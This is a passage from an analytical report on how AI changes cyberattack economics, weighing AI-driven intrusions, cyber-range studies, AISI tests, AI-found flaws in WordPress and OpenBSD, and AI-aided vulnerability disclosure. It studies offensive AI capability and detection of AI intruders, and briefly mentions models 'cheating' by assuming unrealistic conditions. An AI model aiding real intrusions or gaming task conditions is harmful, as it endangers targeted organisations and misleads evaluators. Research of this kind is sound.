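where p is the chance of success, g is what the attacker gains from a success, c is the cost of one attempt, and C is the fixed cost of the exploit, spread over n attempts. For an old exploit that the attacker already has, C is zero, so the break-even cost per attempt is simply p × g. All the numbers in this example are invented:

| Target | Chance of success | Gain from a success | Break-even cost per attempt |
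|---|---|---|---|
| Large company | 1% | $500,000 | $5,000 |
| Small firm | 5% | $2,000 | $100 |
| Household | 1% | $400 | $4 |

Suppose a human attacker needs ten hours per attempt and values an hour at $40. Each attempt then costs $400, so the large company is worth attacking despite its better defenses, but the small firm isn't worth attacking. If AI cuts the cost to $20, the attacker makes an average profit of $80 on each small firm. Households remain unprofitable until an attempt costs less than $4.

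The calculation also shows that cheap attempts can offset a falling success rate. At $400 per attempt, a technique has to work on at least 20% of small firms to pay for itself, but at $20 it has to work on only 1%. Even if defenders cut its success rate from 5% to 2%, an attacker paying $20 per attempt would still make money.

The fixed cost matters most for software with few users. If an exploit costs $10,000 and only 50 small firms run the program, it adds $200 to the cost of each attempt, which is twice what the attempt is worth. An exploit that costs $500 adds only $10. At that price, a flaw that work-averse attackers have ignored for years could become profitable even if no one learns anything new about it.

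Attackers may also pass over profitable targets. A human spending $60 per attempt would make an average profit of $40 from each small firm. With time for only 200 attempts a year, that person would make $8,000 from small firms or $988,000 from large companies, and would choose the large companies as long as there were enough of them. This is the kind of protection Irregular has in mind, and it disappears if attackers can run as many copies of a program as they can pay for.

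The example's weak point is the $2,000 gain from a success, which leaves out the work that follows a break-in. The attacker may still have to find something valuable, negotiate with the victim and launder the money, all at some risk of arrest. If that takes $1,900 worth of effort per small firm, the gain falls to $100 and the break-even cost drops to $5 per attempt, so even the $20 attack would lose money.

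AI could also do some of that work. Carlini and colleagues gave a model the published emails of employees at Enron, the collapsed energy company, and it identified one who was having an affair with a colleague. A criminal could use such information for blackmail. Processing the whole archive this way would have cost several thousand dollars in 2025, so it was not yet a cheap way to make money from ordinary victims.

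*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, by Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), attempts a more realistic version of this calculation. It estimates the number of attackers, how often they try, their chance of success and the damage they do, using judgements from security experts and AI models standing in for experts. AI increased the estimated risk in seven of nine scenarios, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. Still, their result suggests that looking only at the cost of an attempt leaves out much of what AI might change.

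There is no clear evidence yet from observed attacks that criminals have started exploiting flaws they used to neglect. VulnCheck's count of flaws exploited within a month of publication stayed roughly flat into 2026. But this is only weak evidence about small organisations, because attackers could reach many more of them using flaws already on VulnCheck's list, which some owners leave unrepaired for a year or more.

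Premise 4 therefore depends partly on which targets attackers have chosen. Skilled attackers concentrated on valuable targets, which were also the most likely to watch for new techniques and respond to them. If attempts come to take little enough effort, more of the harm could fall on organisations that could adapt but have never had a reason to. Some would then improve. Murphy and Stone note that companies tend to spend far more on security after a successful attack, but they expect much of that spending to come only after substantial damage.

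## How do AI attackers fare against targets that defend themselves?

Attackers have less reason to persist with a difficult target when each attempt takes less effort. One attacker with AI tools behaved this way while breaking into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026, according to AWS's security report *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026). A firewall controls the traffic into and out of a network, so an attacker who takes one over can often get further inside.

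AWS believes the attacker was a Russian-speaking individual or small group looking for money, with low to medium technical skill. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to write most of the tools, plan the attacks and suggest next steps. Amazon's researchers know this because the attacker left plans, code and victims' data unencrypted on a public server.

### Weak passwords and patched servers

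The attacker looked for firewall login pages that anyone on the internet could reach and tried commonly reused passwords on devices protected only by a password. They didn't exploit any flaw in the firewalls. The firewalls held maps of the networks behind them and more passwords. In several organisations, the attacker then took over Active Directory, the Microsoft system that manages a company's accounts and permissions.

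This half of the case is evidence against the argument that attack techniques stop being dangerous once they are publicly known. Password guessing worked hundreds of times in less than six weeks, even though it is one of the best-documented techniques and a second login step would have stopped most of these break-ins.

The other half supports the argument. The attacker also tried to exploit software flaws catalogued in 2019, 2023 and 2024, but mostly failed. According to the attacker's notes, the victims had patched the service, closed the connection the exploit needed or run a version without the flaw. In the notes on one network they had already entered, the attacker called the most important systems "well-protected". The AI's instructions were technically accurate, but the attacker could not adapt them when a network differed from the plan, and moved on to easier victims.

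An attacker could get past an organisation's firewall because of a weak password, then fail against the well-patched servers behind it. TrustedSec described this kind of uneven defence. But the case doesn't show how often either kind of attack succeeds, because AWS does not report how many firewalls the attacker tried. The figure of 600 also counts devices, not victims, and some of the devices belonged to the same organisation. It is also unclear how many of the failures were due to the AI and how many to the person using it, who could not debug a failed exploit.

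Other real intrusions involved less human work but provide less evidence about defences. In November 2025, Anthropic reported what *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells cyber services, calls the first large espionage campaign conducted almost entirely by AI. That description doesn't indicate how well the victims had protected themselves. Booz Allen also says that the AI discovered new flaws in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so that case doesn't test documented techniques alone.

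### The same networks with and without a defender

Simulated networks allow a fairer comparison, because researchers can run the same attack with and without a defender. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues did this in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), with Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker. Newer models have since overtaken Opus 4.6. Most of the team works at Alias Robotics, which develops the agent software used for both attack and defense. Others work at the company that supplied two of the four networks. Both companies benefit if AI agents look like capable attackers and useful defenders.

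Two of the networks came from MHBench, an open-source test platform. The smaller one has 6 machines and is modeled on the Equifax breach, and the larger one has 30. Both contain web servers with a Struts flaw from 2017. The attacker had 60 minutes to collect "flags", pieces of data placed on the machines to prove that an intruder reached them. In some runs the defending AI controlled a single machine, in others one agent controlled the whole network, and in the rest every machine had its own agent.

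The other two networks are professional training exercises with no time limit, one modelled on a technology company and one on two organisations in a military intelligence scenario. Here the defender had a 30-minute head start. It also had a map of the network, administrator passwords for every machine and access to the monitoring systems, all of which the attacker had to obtain for itself. The defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model that organisations can run on their own computers.

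| Network and defence | No defender | Opus 4.6 defends | alias2-mini defends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines, one defended | 6 of 6 flags | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| 6 machines, all defended | 6 of 6 flags | 0 | 0 |
| 30 machines, one defended | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 | 18 to 20 |
| 30 machines, all defended | 20 of 30 flags | 0 | 0 |
| Technology company | 11 of 13 machines | 6 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| Military scenario | 16 machines | 0 | 0 |

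On the MHBench networks, a defence that covered every machine stopped the attacker completely in all eight runs. The defenders won because they were faster. They finished their first round of protective changes in 3 to 15 minutes, while the attacker needed at least 22 minutes to capture a flag even when unopposed. The AI running the defence cost between $1.31 and $63 per session.

Defending one machine achieved little because the larger network had ten web servers with the same flaw, and the attacker used the other nine. This fits the cases of cockpit doors and GPS jamming, which worked because they covered nearly every target the attacker could reach.

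Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe the result as a fall from 100% to 0% on both networks, but the attacker captured only 67% of the flags on the larger one even when no one defended it. The defenders of that network stopped the attacker by blocking connections so broadly that every server became unreachable. A real company that did this would take its own website offline, which some attackers would count as a success.

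### Professional exercises

In the military scenario, the Opus 4.6 defender blocked the attacker at the outer firewalls and mail servers. The attacker spent another six hours trying to get around the block but took over no machines. The alias2-mini defender got the same score but contributed little to it. It put its blocking rules on its own machine instead of the firewalls, and watched a part of the network where nothing was happening. Strong passwords and limits on login attempts, both already in place, kept the attacker out.

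The contrast with the undefended runs is smaller than it looks in the table. Without a defender, the attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take over this network, and one session of about four hours reached only 3 machines. One defended run lasted less than seven hours and the other less than five, so some of the difference between 16 machines and none may come from time and luck.

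The attacker won the technology-company exercise even when Opus 4.6 was defending. Opus changed the password of every account in Active Directory but left the factory passwords on the monitoring systems, which had recorded the commands it used to set the new ones. The attacker logged in to the monitoring system, read a new administrator password and took control of all the accounts. The defence lengthened the attack from about 4 hours to about 12. The fall from 11 machines to 6 is weaker evidence that the defence helped, because an earlier undefended session had also ended at 6 after some workstations crashed.

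Against alias2-mini, the attacker did as well as it had with no defender. alias2-mini removed malicious programs left by an earlier intruder, but it changed no passwords, and the attacker had copied all the account credentials within two hours. The defender later locked itself out of its own machine. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues note that they wrote the instructions for Opus 4.6 and did not adapt them for alias2-mini, so better instructions might have helped it.

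The headline claim that defenders cut the attacker's success to between 0% and 55% leaves out the defenders' worst results. The 55% seems to come from dividing the attacker's total of 6 machines with defenders present by its total of 11 without them. When only one MHBench machine had a defender, the attacker still captured 60–70% of the flags. The study also appears to have run most configurations only once, although results varied. On the larger MHBench network, the attacker captured more flags in one defended run than in the undefended run.

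With no defender present, the attacker took over the technology company using only default or reused passwords and ordinary administration tools, without exploiting any software flaw. All of these techniques were well documented, and defenders could make them worthless or leave them fully effective, depending on how thoroughly they acted. For premise 2, that defenders act on what they know, how thoroughly defenders act seems to matter more than whether they are present.

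### Contests that penalise downtime

Blocking every connection is an easy defence if nobody needs the service. *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study that shares two authors with *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, used a contest that deducted points for blocking every connection. Two teams each received an identical vulnerable machine, one AI agent to defend it and another to attack the opponent's. The defending agents had full control of their machines, while the attacking agents had only an address. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4, now an old model, and each match lasted 15 minutes.

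The 23 matches gave 46 results for each role:

| Result | Teams | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker got into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28% |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54% |
| Defender patched a flaw and kept all services running | 11 | 24% |
| Defender did both and nobody got in | 7 | 15% |

Defenders seem to have a clear advantage over attackers if patching one flaw counts as success (54% versus 28%, p = 0.019). The advantage disappears once the services also have to keep running, because defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw and broke something in the process.

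Balassone and colleagues correctly conclude that attackers had no significant advantage either, but this is not evidence that the two sides are equal. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the attackers' 28% and the defenders' 24% runs from a 14-point advantage for defenders to a 22-point advantage for attackers. The two percentages also measure different tasks, so even a precise comparison would not settle whether defence works.

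In the match-by-match results, attackers got into 8 of the 25 machines whose defenders had patched something (32%) and 5 of the 21 whose defenders had patched nothing (24%). So patching did not visibly protect the machines. Some patches may have come too late or fixed a flaw other than the one the attacker used. Machines with obvious flaws are also easier both to attack and to patch, which would hide a real benefit from patching.

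Only one attacker gained full control of a machine, and 12 of the 23 matches ended in a draw. The short matches probably helped the defenders, since an attack with several stages takes time. People also had to redirect the agents at times, so the contest was not purely AI against AI.

### An undefended network in 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, began with a simulated company network that nobody defends. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. In tests from April 2026, described in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

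A month later, a newer version finished 6 of 10 attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. With so few attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 could be chance. But the newer version also completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

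These networks lacked active defenders and much of the usual security software, and a model faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI therefore said it could not be sure how the model would perform against well-defended systems.

A rough calculation shows how much alarms could matter in a long attack. Suppose each of the 32 steps has an independent 5% chance of setting off an alarm that ends the attack. The chance of completing all of them unnoticed is

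0.95^32 ≈ 19%

A model that would otherwise finish 60% of its attempts would then finish about 12%. If the chance of an alarm is only 1% per step, the model would finish about 43%. Both figures hold only if somebody responds to the alarm and removes the intruder. An attacker who doesn't care which company they break into could accept a 12% success rate and try other companies.

### A hardened network

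AISI's next major test, Zero Energy, had much stronger protection. It simulates a company with separate networks for office work, administration and research. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. AISI did not deliberately leave a way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), those two OpenAI models took over the simulated company in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

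A model solved AISI's hardened test network the first time AISI used the network, which had taken five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). These costs would not deter a criminal expecting to earn thousands of dollars from a large company. However, AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop these models from helping with attacks.

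Zero Energy's network also had gaps that left it somewhat short of a fully hardened target. Software on its machines blocked some attacks automatically, but no person or AI responded to intrusions. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials because it did not work well in the simulation. Help Net Security reports that a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.

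Real networks have mistakes like that too. The NCSC's Peter Haigh thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many working ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But the simulated network was small, with no real users, cloud services or old equipment. These differences could make it easier or harder to attack than a real network, since old equipment offers more openings but a larger network takes longer to understand.

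The two models got in by forming hypotheses about the protected services, running experiments and building their own tools, rather than by working through a list of published attacks. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier network tests. Known techniques may well have lost most of their value against this network, but the models could do more than repeat them. The test therefore mainly counts against premise 5 of the argument from publicity, that a model which relies on coverage cannot easily produce novel techniques.

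### Would a security team have noticed?

Haigh says the Zero Energy result is no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. The test had no such team, so it also gives no evidence that one would catch a model.

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* offers some evidence about detection from a smaller exercise. AISI staff tested several models on a copy of its own research platform, with the same detection systems as the real one. An AI agent started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach data it was not allowed to see. One model found a five-step route for less than £150. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed this route.

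One basic commercial detection product flagged none of the agents' activity as a security event. A more advanced one detected some of it, including repeated attempts to take on other users' credentials. An organisation that has bought a detection product may therefore still miss this kind of intruder, depending on the product.

The AI attackers in the *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* experiments were easy to notice. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues told them to be stealthy, but in the technology-company exercise the Opus 4.6 defender detected more than 6,000 password guesses by the attacker. The researchers acknowledge that such conspicuous behavior probably makes their defenders look better at detection than they would be against a careful intruder.

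If newer models are equally noisy, a team would have plenty of time to respond to an attack that takes 15 hours. In the technology-company exercise, the Opus 4.6 defender noticed the attacker after about two hours, and the alias2-mini defender noticed after about 20 minutes. But alias2-mini lost nearly twice as many machines because it hadn't changed the passwords the attacker was using.

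## How much novelty does an attack need, and can AI models supply it?

AISI's hardened-network test is evidence against premise 5, that a model which relies on coverage cannot easily supply novelty, but the premise is vague about what counts as novel. Finding one more coding mistake in a popular program is far easier than inventing a new kind of attack, and an attacker may never need to invent one.

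### Three kinds of novelty

An attack can use a new instance of a known class of weakness, a new combination of known steps, or a new class. Different defences make each of them necessary:

| What is new | Example | Defence that makes it necessary |
|---|---|---|
| An instance | Another injection flaw in a program whose owner has patched the earlier ones | Prompt patching |
| A combination | Several minor flaws that together give control of a machine | Layers of protection, so that one flaw is not enough |
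| A class | The first injection attack, before anyone knew that programs could mistake data for instructions | Designs that rule out the known classes |

If an owner installs every patch promptly, attackers have to find an unpublished flaw, but it can be the same kind as earlier ones. Layers of protection make attacks harder. Linux, for example, puts its core at random locations in memory, so an attacker who has found a flaw that allows writing to memory doesn't know where to write. The attacker needs a second flaw that reveals the location, and then has to make the two work together.

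Attackers need a new class of attack only when defences have ruled out every known class that could work, which is rare. Memory-safe programming languages come close to ruling out memory corruption. But *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model found a memory flaw in a supposedly memory-safe program that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart. Such languages let programmers switch off the protection where code has to deal directly with hardware, and the flaw was in one of those places. The model failed to build a working exploit for it.

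### What was new in past zero-day attacks

If attackers often needed new kinds of attack, we would expect to see them in zero-day attacks, many of which are the work of skilled, well-funded groups. *Zero Day Attacks* (Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju, 2026) covers 42 incidents from a four-year period, drawn from public databases of flaws and security companies' reports. For each incident, it records the flaw, its cause and how the attackers reached it. It concludes that the novelty lay in the flaws rather than in the attackers' behaviour, which mostly followed familiar patterns.

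They also sorted the flaws in two larger catalogues. Google's Project Zero lists 380 zero-days from 2014 to 2025, and the ZERO-DAY.cz database lists 892 from 2006 to 2025, with a large overlap. Most of the flaws in Google's catalogue belonged to two old classes, with about 71% involving memory corruption and another 19% involving errors of logic or design.

The finding is less secure than it appears from these numbers. Jibunoh and colleagues looked for the source of novelty only in their own 42 incidents. The two catalogues describe flaws but contain little information about what attackers did after using them, so they can't be used to confirm that the behaviour was familiar. ChatGPT first labelled the records and people then checked every label, but there is no figure for how many they corrected.

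The definition of a zero-day also limits what the data can show about novelty. Every zero-day involves an undisclosed flaw, and Jibunoh and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that use a new method on a known flaw. Their data can therefore test only whether zero-day attackers also behave in new ways, and they used a loose standard for "familiar" behavior. Their main example is Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in a logging component used by a huge number of programs. They classify the technique as old because it let attackers run their own code on a server. But running code on a server is a goal, not a technique, and nearly every serious attack would be familiar by that standard.

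Still, the broad result agrees with other evidence. Many of the zero-days Google studied were variants of earlier flaws, and Carlini and colleagues observe that human experts also mostly reuse known classes. Even attackers with plenty of money and skill seem to need only new instances of known classes. The test for premise 5 is therefore whether a model can supply those instances and the combinations needed against better-protected software.

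### A new way into WordPress

In July 2026, Adam Kues, a researcher at the security company Searchlight Cyber, used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to find a way to take over WordPress sites without a password. The attack combined two flaws, which WordPress patched on 17 July. The combination was the first critical flaw of this kind in WordPress's core program in nearly a decade, according to Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026).

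Kues describes the search in Searchlight Cyber's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026). He adapted instructions that OpenAI had published for an attempt on a famous mathematical problem. They told the model to run up to four agents at once, start with very different ideas, abandon an approach when it stalled and keep working for at least six hours. Kues gave the agents a copy of the code without its change history, because he finds that models otherwise look there or online for hints. He also required the attack to work against a typical installation because, in his experience, models sometimes "cheat" by assuming unusual settings or conditions that an attacker could never create.

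The agents first found a way to inject instructions into a database query. Kues did not quite believe it, so he set up an ordinary WordPress site on another server and asked the model to steal the administrator's email address, which took a couple of minutes. He then asked whether the flaw could lead to full control of a site. About four hours later, the model had chained it with several normal WordPress features to gain administrator rights.

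The initial flaw was a new instance of injection, one of the oldest classes of weakness. The rest of the attack was a difficult new combination. Kues needed much longer to understand it than the model had needed to build it, and he is certain that no human researcher could have found and completed the whole chain in ten hours without AI. He has a professional interest in the result being impressive, but two other companies reproduced the full attack within days, which confirms that it worked.

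The feature containing the first flaw dates from 2020, so people had at most six years to find it, even though they had examined WordPress for two decades. That makes the case a little less remarkable as a discovery in old code.

Only the first attacker has to come up with something new, because others can copy an attack once it is public. In this case, working exploit code appeared within hours of the patch, and reports of mass exploitation followed on 19 July, according to Searchlight Cyber's *wp2shell* (2026).

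Searchlight Cyber's researchers also used AI to find several critical flaws in cPanel, a widely used program for managing websites, though criminals had already been exploiting one of them for two months. In August 2026, the security company Wiz used its own tool and models from Google and OpenAI to find a flaw in PHP, the language WordPress is written in. A day later, its researchers had confirmed that the flaw let a stranger run code on sites built with Drupal, another publishing system, according to a timeline quoted by software developer Simon Willison.

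### Old flaws in well-examined code

Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview involved less human guidance. Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code on a machine without internet access and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. They ran many copies, each focused on a different file, and started with the files the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then reviewed the reports and discarded unimportant ones.

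Three of the flaws it found had been in public code for a long time:

| Program | Age of the flaw | What an attacker could do | Size of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security | 27 years | Crash a machine over the network | About 1,000 runs, under $20,000 |
| FFmpeg, software for processing video | 16 years | Crash the program, and probably not much more | Several hundred runs, about $10,000 |
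| FreeBSD, another operating system | 17 years | Take complete control of some file servers | Several hours, hundreds of files |

The searches of OpenBSD and FFmpeg also found other flaws, including several dozen in OpenBSD. All three flaws in the table are memory errors, a familiar class of flaw. In the FreeBSD case, a textbook example, the program copies more data into a space than the space can hold. Modern systems have protections against this mistake, but none of the usual ones covered that part of FreeBSD.

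The age of a flaw is a poor guide to how hard it is to find. Carlini and colleagues suggest that people skip some files because they assume someone has already checked them, and TrustedSec likewise thinks that people focus on the parts of a program they expect to be interesting. A model that reads every important file will find flaws in the ones people skipped, even without much originality.

Linux was a stricter test because its protections overlap. Mythos Preview found several memory flaws that an attacker could trigger over the network, but after several thousand scans it had not turned any of them into a working attack. When it started from an ordinary user's account on the machine, however, it gained full control in nearly a dozen cases by combining two, three or four flaws. The model could therefore supply new combinations, but not against every kind of layered defence. Carlini and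 colleagues expect models to weaken protections that mainly make an attacker's work tedious, but expect those that put up a hard barrier to remain useful.

Anthropic is making these claims about its own model. When the report came out in April 2026, software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws it counts, so outsiders could check very little. Anthropic published digital fingerprints of some unreleased reports, which will prove that the documents existed but not that they are correct. It also hired professional testers to review 198 reports, and their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases.

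Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, provides some outside confirmation. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that one Firefox release fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had identified. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says the company has found no category of flaw that people can find and the model can't, and has seen no flaw from the model that an elite human researcher could not have found. These observations suggest that the model can do what the best human experts do, much faster, but does not yet exceed their abilities.

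That is enough to weaken the argument from publicity, because experts usually find new instances of known classes of flaw. Willison quotes a passage arguing that a leading model already encodes every documented class before anyone gives it a task. If that is roughly right, this coverage can help a model produce novel attacks. Even after everyone has patched a flaw, a write-up of it still teaches a model what such flaws look like.

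### Remembering an answer and working one out

A model can succeed by repeating a solution from its training data (recall) or by applying what it learned to a case it has not seen (transfer). The difference matters because defenders have had time to fix the weaknesses that recalled solutions exploit.

Tests on known flaws tend to mix the two. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) reports that a research team reproduced hundreds of vulnerabilities from public information in September 2025. Reproducing them helps attackers whose targets are unpatched, but it requires little transfer if the public material already explains how each flaw works.

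Mythos Preview sometimes recalls solutions too. When Carlini and colleagues asked it to exploit known Linux flaws, it referred to published walkthroughs in a few cases. In a larger exercise, they gave it 100 Linux flaws reported in 2024 and 2025. It chose 40 that looked usable and built a successful attack for more than half of those. The two attacks they describe in detail each cost less than $2,000 and took a day or less. Carlini and colleagues doubt that recall explains the results, because the model wrote equally sophisticated exploits for flaws that nobody had published. Their reasoning is sound, but we still don't know how many of the successful attacks relied at least partly on memory.

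One cleaner method is to test a model on flaws published after its training data ends, as Xiao and colleagues did with Windows. Mythos Preview succeeded on 8 of the 21 Windows flaws (38%), compared with more than 50% of the Linux flaws. This gap does not measure recall, partly because the model itself had picked the 40 Linux flaws as promising from a list of 100. Its success rate over the full list may have been little more than 20%. Linux also has public source code, unlike Windows.

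In the Windows test, the model also had the patches to work from. A model searching for undiscovered flaws doesn't have that help either. No write-up of the WordPress or OpenBSD flaw existed, so the models could not have recalled one.

An undiscovered flaw may closely resemble a published one, as many zero-days found by humans do. A model that finds such a flaw can't be recalling it, but the finding doesn't show how far the model's knowledge transferred. A tester could measure that better by disguising known flaws, for example by moving them into unrelated programs and changing the surrounding code. If a model did well on the originals but worse as the disguises improved, its apparent skill would depend on close similarity to its training data.

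The WordPress attack is stronger evidence of distant transfer than the FreeBSD one. Published examples of injection could help a model recognise the first flaw, but the later steps depended on how particular WordPress features interact, which the model had to work out from the code.

The ability seems to be very recent. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, produced working exploits for a set of Firefox flaws only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 in the same experiment, though in a test version of the browser that lacked some of its usual protections. Premise 5 was a fair description of most models until early 2026. For the strongest models, it is no longer true of new instances and is becoming untrue of combinations.

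### How much credit should the models get?

TrustedSec is more skeptical about the model's role in the WordPress case. It thinks the model mainly supplied persistence, and that someone else could point the same model at the same code and find nothing. Kues also contributed a good deal by choosing the target, writing the instructions, checking the first result and asking the model to take it further. He thinks AI is still quite bad at decisions like what to investigate and for how long.

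This matters if good direction is scarce, but criminals don't need an expert to tell them that a flaw in WordPress would be valuable, and Kues has published his instructions. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, reach a similar conclusion about AI capabilities as of April 2026. An earlier study by their organisation, RAND, found no statistically significant benefit from AI help, and participants almost never solved its harder challenges.

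Failed runs are a better objection to the prices in the headlines. Kues puts the cost of the WordPress attack at about $25, his share of a $200 subscription, but he reports one successful search and no failures. Similarly, the run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, while the whole search cost nearly $20,000. If each run costs $25 and a share q of them succeed, the expected cost of a success is

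25 / q

If one run in 100 succeeds, each success costs $2,500. If somebody also has to spend $100 worth of time checking each run, the cost rises to $12,500. (The success rate and the checking cost are invented.) Kues says that exploit brokers, who buy unpublished attacks and resell them, pay $500,000 for one like his, so the higher cost is 2.5% of the price.

Checking is easy mainly for certain kinds of flaw. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because an existing tool reliably detects them as a program runs. They had earlier sent Mozilla 112 Firefox flaws found by Opus 4.6, and all of them were real. The tool does not detect errors of logic, such as a login check that someone can bypass. Mythos Preview found many of those as well, but Carlini and colleagues could not confirm them with the same near-certainty.

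Attackers who can install the software themselves have much the same advantage as researchers, because they can try an exploit thousands of times on their own copy unnoticed. They have no copy of a company's own network to practise on, and each failed attempt there may alert someone. Automatic checking therefore makes new attacks easier to develop mostly against widely used products. An organisation's particular arrangement of accounts, permissions and monitoring gets more protection from being unique, provided someone is watching for failed attempts.

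### Has AI found a new class of attack?

The techniques Mythos Preview used are well understood, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge, although the flaws and the ways it chained them were new. The same is true of the WordPress attack. In the first half of 2026, a sceptic could fairly have said that no AI had been shown to invent a new class of attack.

James Kettle, director of research at the security company PortSwigger, set out to challenge that view. He built a system called the HTTP Terminator to study attacks in which two web servers differ on where one request ends and the next begins. He had researched these attacks for four years, so he was well placed to recognise an old technique presented as a new one. The system split 138 technical specifications into 15,000 fragments and used these to generate 30,000 possible attacks. It then tried them on live websites whose owners had authorised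 such testing and confirmed about 700 vulnerable systems, according to PortSwigger's *Can AI Do Novel Research?* (2026).

Kettle claims that the project led to several significant discoveries, including a "genuinely new class of vulnerability" that he calls Shared-Parser Confusion. He and the system produced that class together, at the stage when one unusual result suggests what to look for next. Hughes (2026), also writing for PortSwigger, says in *Can AI invent new attack techniques?* that the strongest results came at this stage, with the system generating and testing ideas while Kettle recognised which were worth pursuing.

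Whether the discovery is a new class is also partly a matter of judgement. Its name suggests a fault in how programs interpret their input, which is an old kind of problem, and other specialists may decide it belongs to an existing class. PortSwigger sells security-testing software, including an AI product that Kettle's work helped shape. The vulnerable websites are better evidence that the system worked than that it created something fundamentally new.

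One detail of the project still gives premise 5 some support. PentesterLab's *AI as a research partner, not a replacement* (2026) notes in its summary of Kettle's work that giving a model more context can make it less creative by tying it too closely to known techniques. The knowledge that helps a model recognise the next injection flaw may therefore hinder its search for a kind of weakness nobody has described. This will hold back few attackers while programmers keep making the old mistakes.

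## Does AI help defenders close known gaps sooner?

A model that spots old mistakes in new code is as useful to the company that wrote the code as to an attacker. If the company finds the flaw first, it can release a fix before anyone attacks. But attackers can learn about the flaw from the fix. Premise 2, that defenders act on what they know, therefore depends partly on whether AI speeds up defenders or attackers more.

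### Thirteen companies with early access

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of large American organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could search their own software and open-source programs for flaws. The programme, Project Glasswing, began with twelve members, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and Anthropic itself, and IBM joined in May. Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London studies what happened to these thirteen firms in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*

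Mosk uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change at firms that have access to the model with the change at firms that don't. A plain before-and-after comparison would also include the effects of everything else that changed in 2026. If firms with access publish three times as many flaws as before and firms without it publish 1.5 times as many, the estimated effect of access is a doubling. This estimate is valid only if the number of published flaws would have grown at the same rate in both groups without access.

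The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, because Anthropic's terms bar Chinese-controlled companies from using any of its models. A second group is 26 large firms from other countries, mostly technology companies. Some of them may have gained access when Anthropic expanded the programme in June, so comparisons with them stop in May.

Relative to the Chinese firms, the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120%, or 36 more flaws per firm each month. High-impact flaws rose by about 150%. The 120% estimate counts every firm equally. Giving more weight to firms with many flaws, such as Microsoft and Google, raises it to about 210%.

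Chinese firms are an imperfect comparison because they are smaller and must follow state rules on disclosure. Mosk found no sign that those rules or their effects changed around the launch, and found no effect when testing a pretend launch date one year earlier. The increase was only about 40% when measured against the 26 other large firms (95% interval −5% to 107%), but that comparison covers just the first two months, when the gap with the Chinese firms was also smaller. Some of the effect may also be due to Claude Opus 4.6, a public model that Chinese firms could not use either. When Mosk separates the two models, the estimated rise from access to Mythos Preview is about 63%.

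The clearest evidence that the model mattered is the rise in flaws found by Glasswing firms' own staff, from about 4 published flaws a month at the average firm before the launch to 32 afterwards. Reports from outsiders also roughly tripled, mostly because new people began to report. Established outside researchers seem to have moved to other software. Those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' products. Part of that decline may continue an earlier trend, but the shift suggests that software outside the programme also got more scrutiny.

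### Did repairs keep up?

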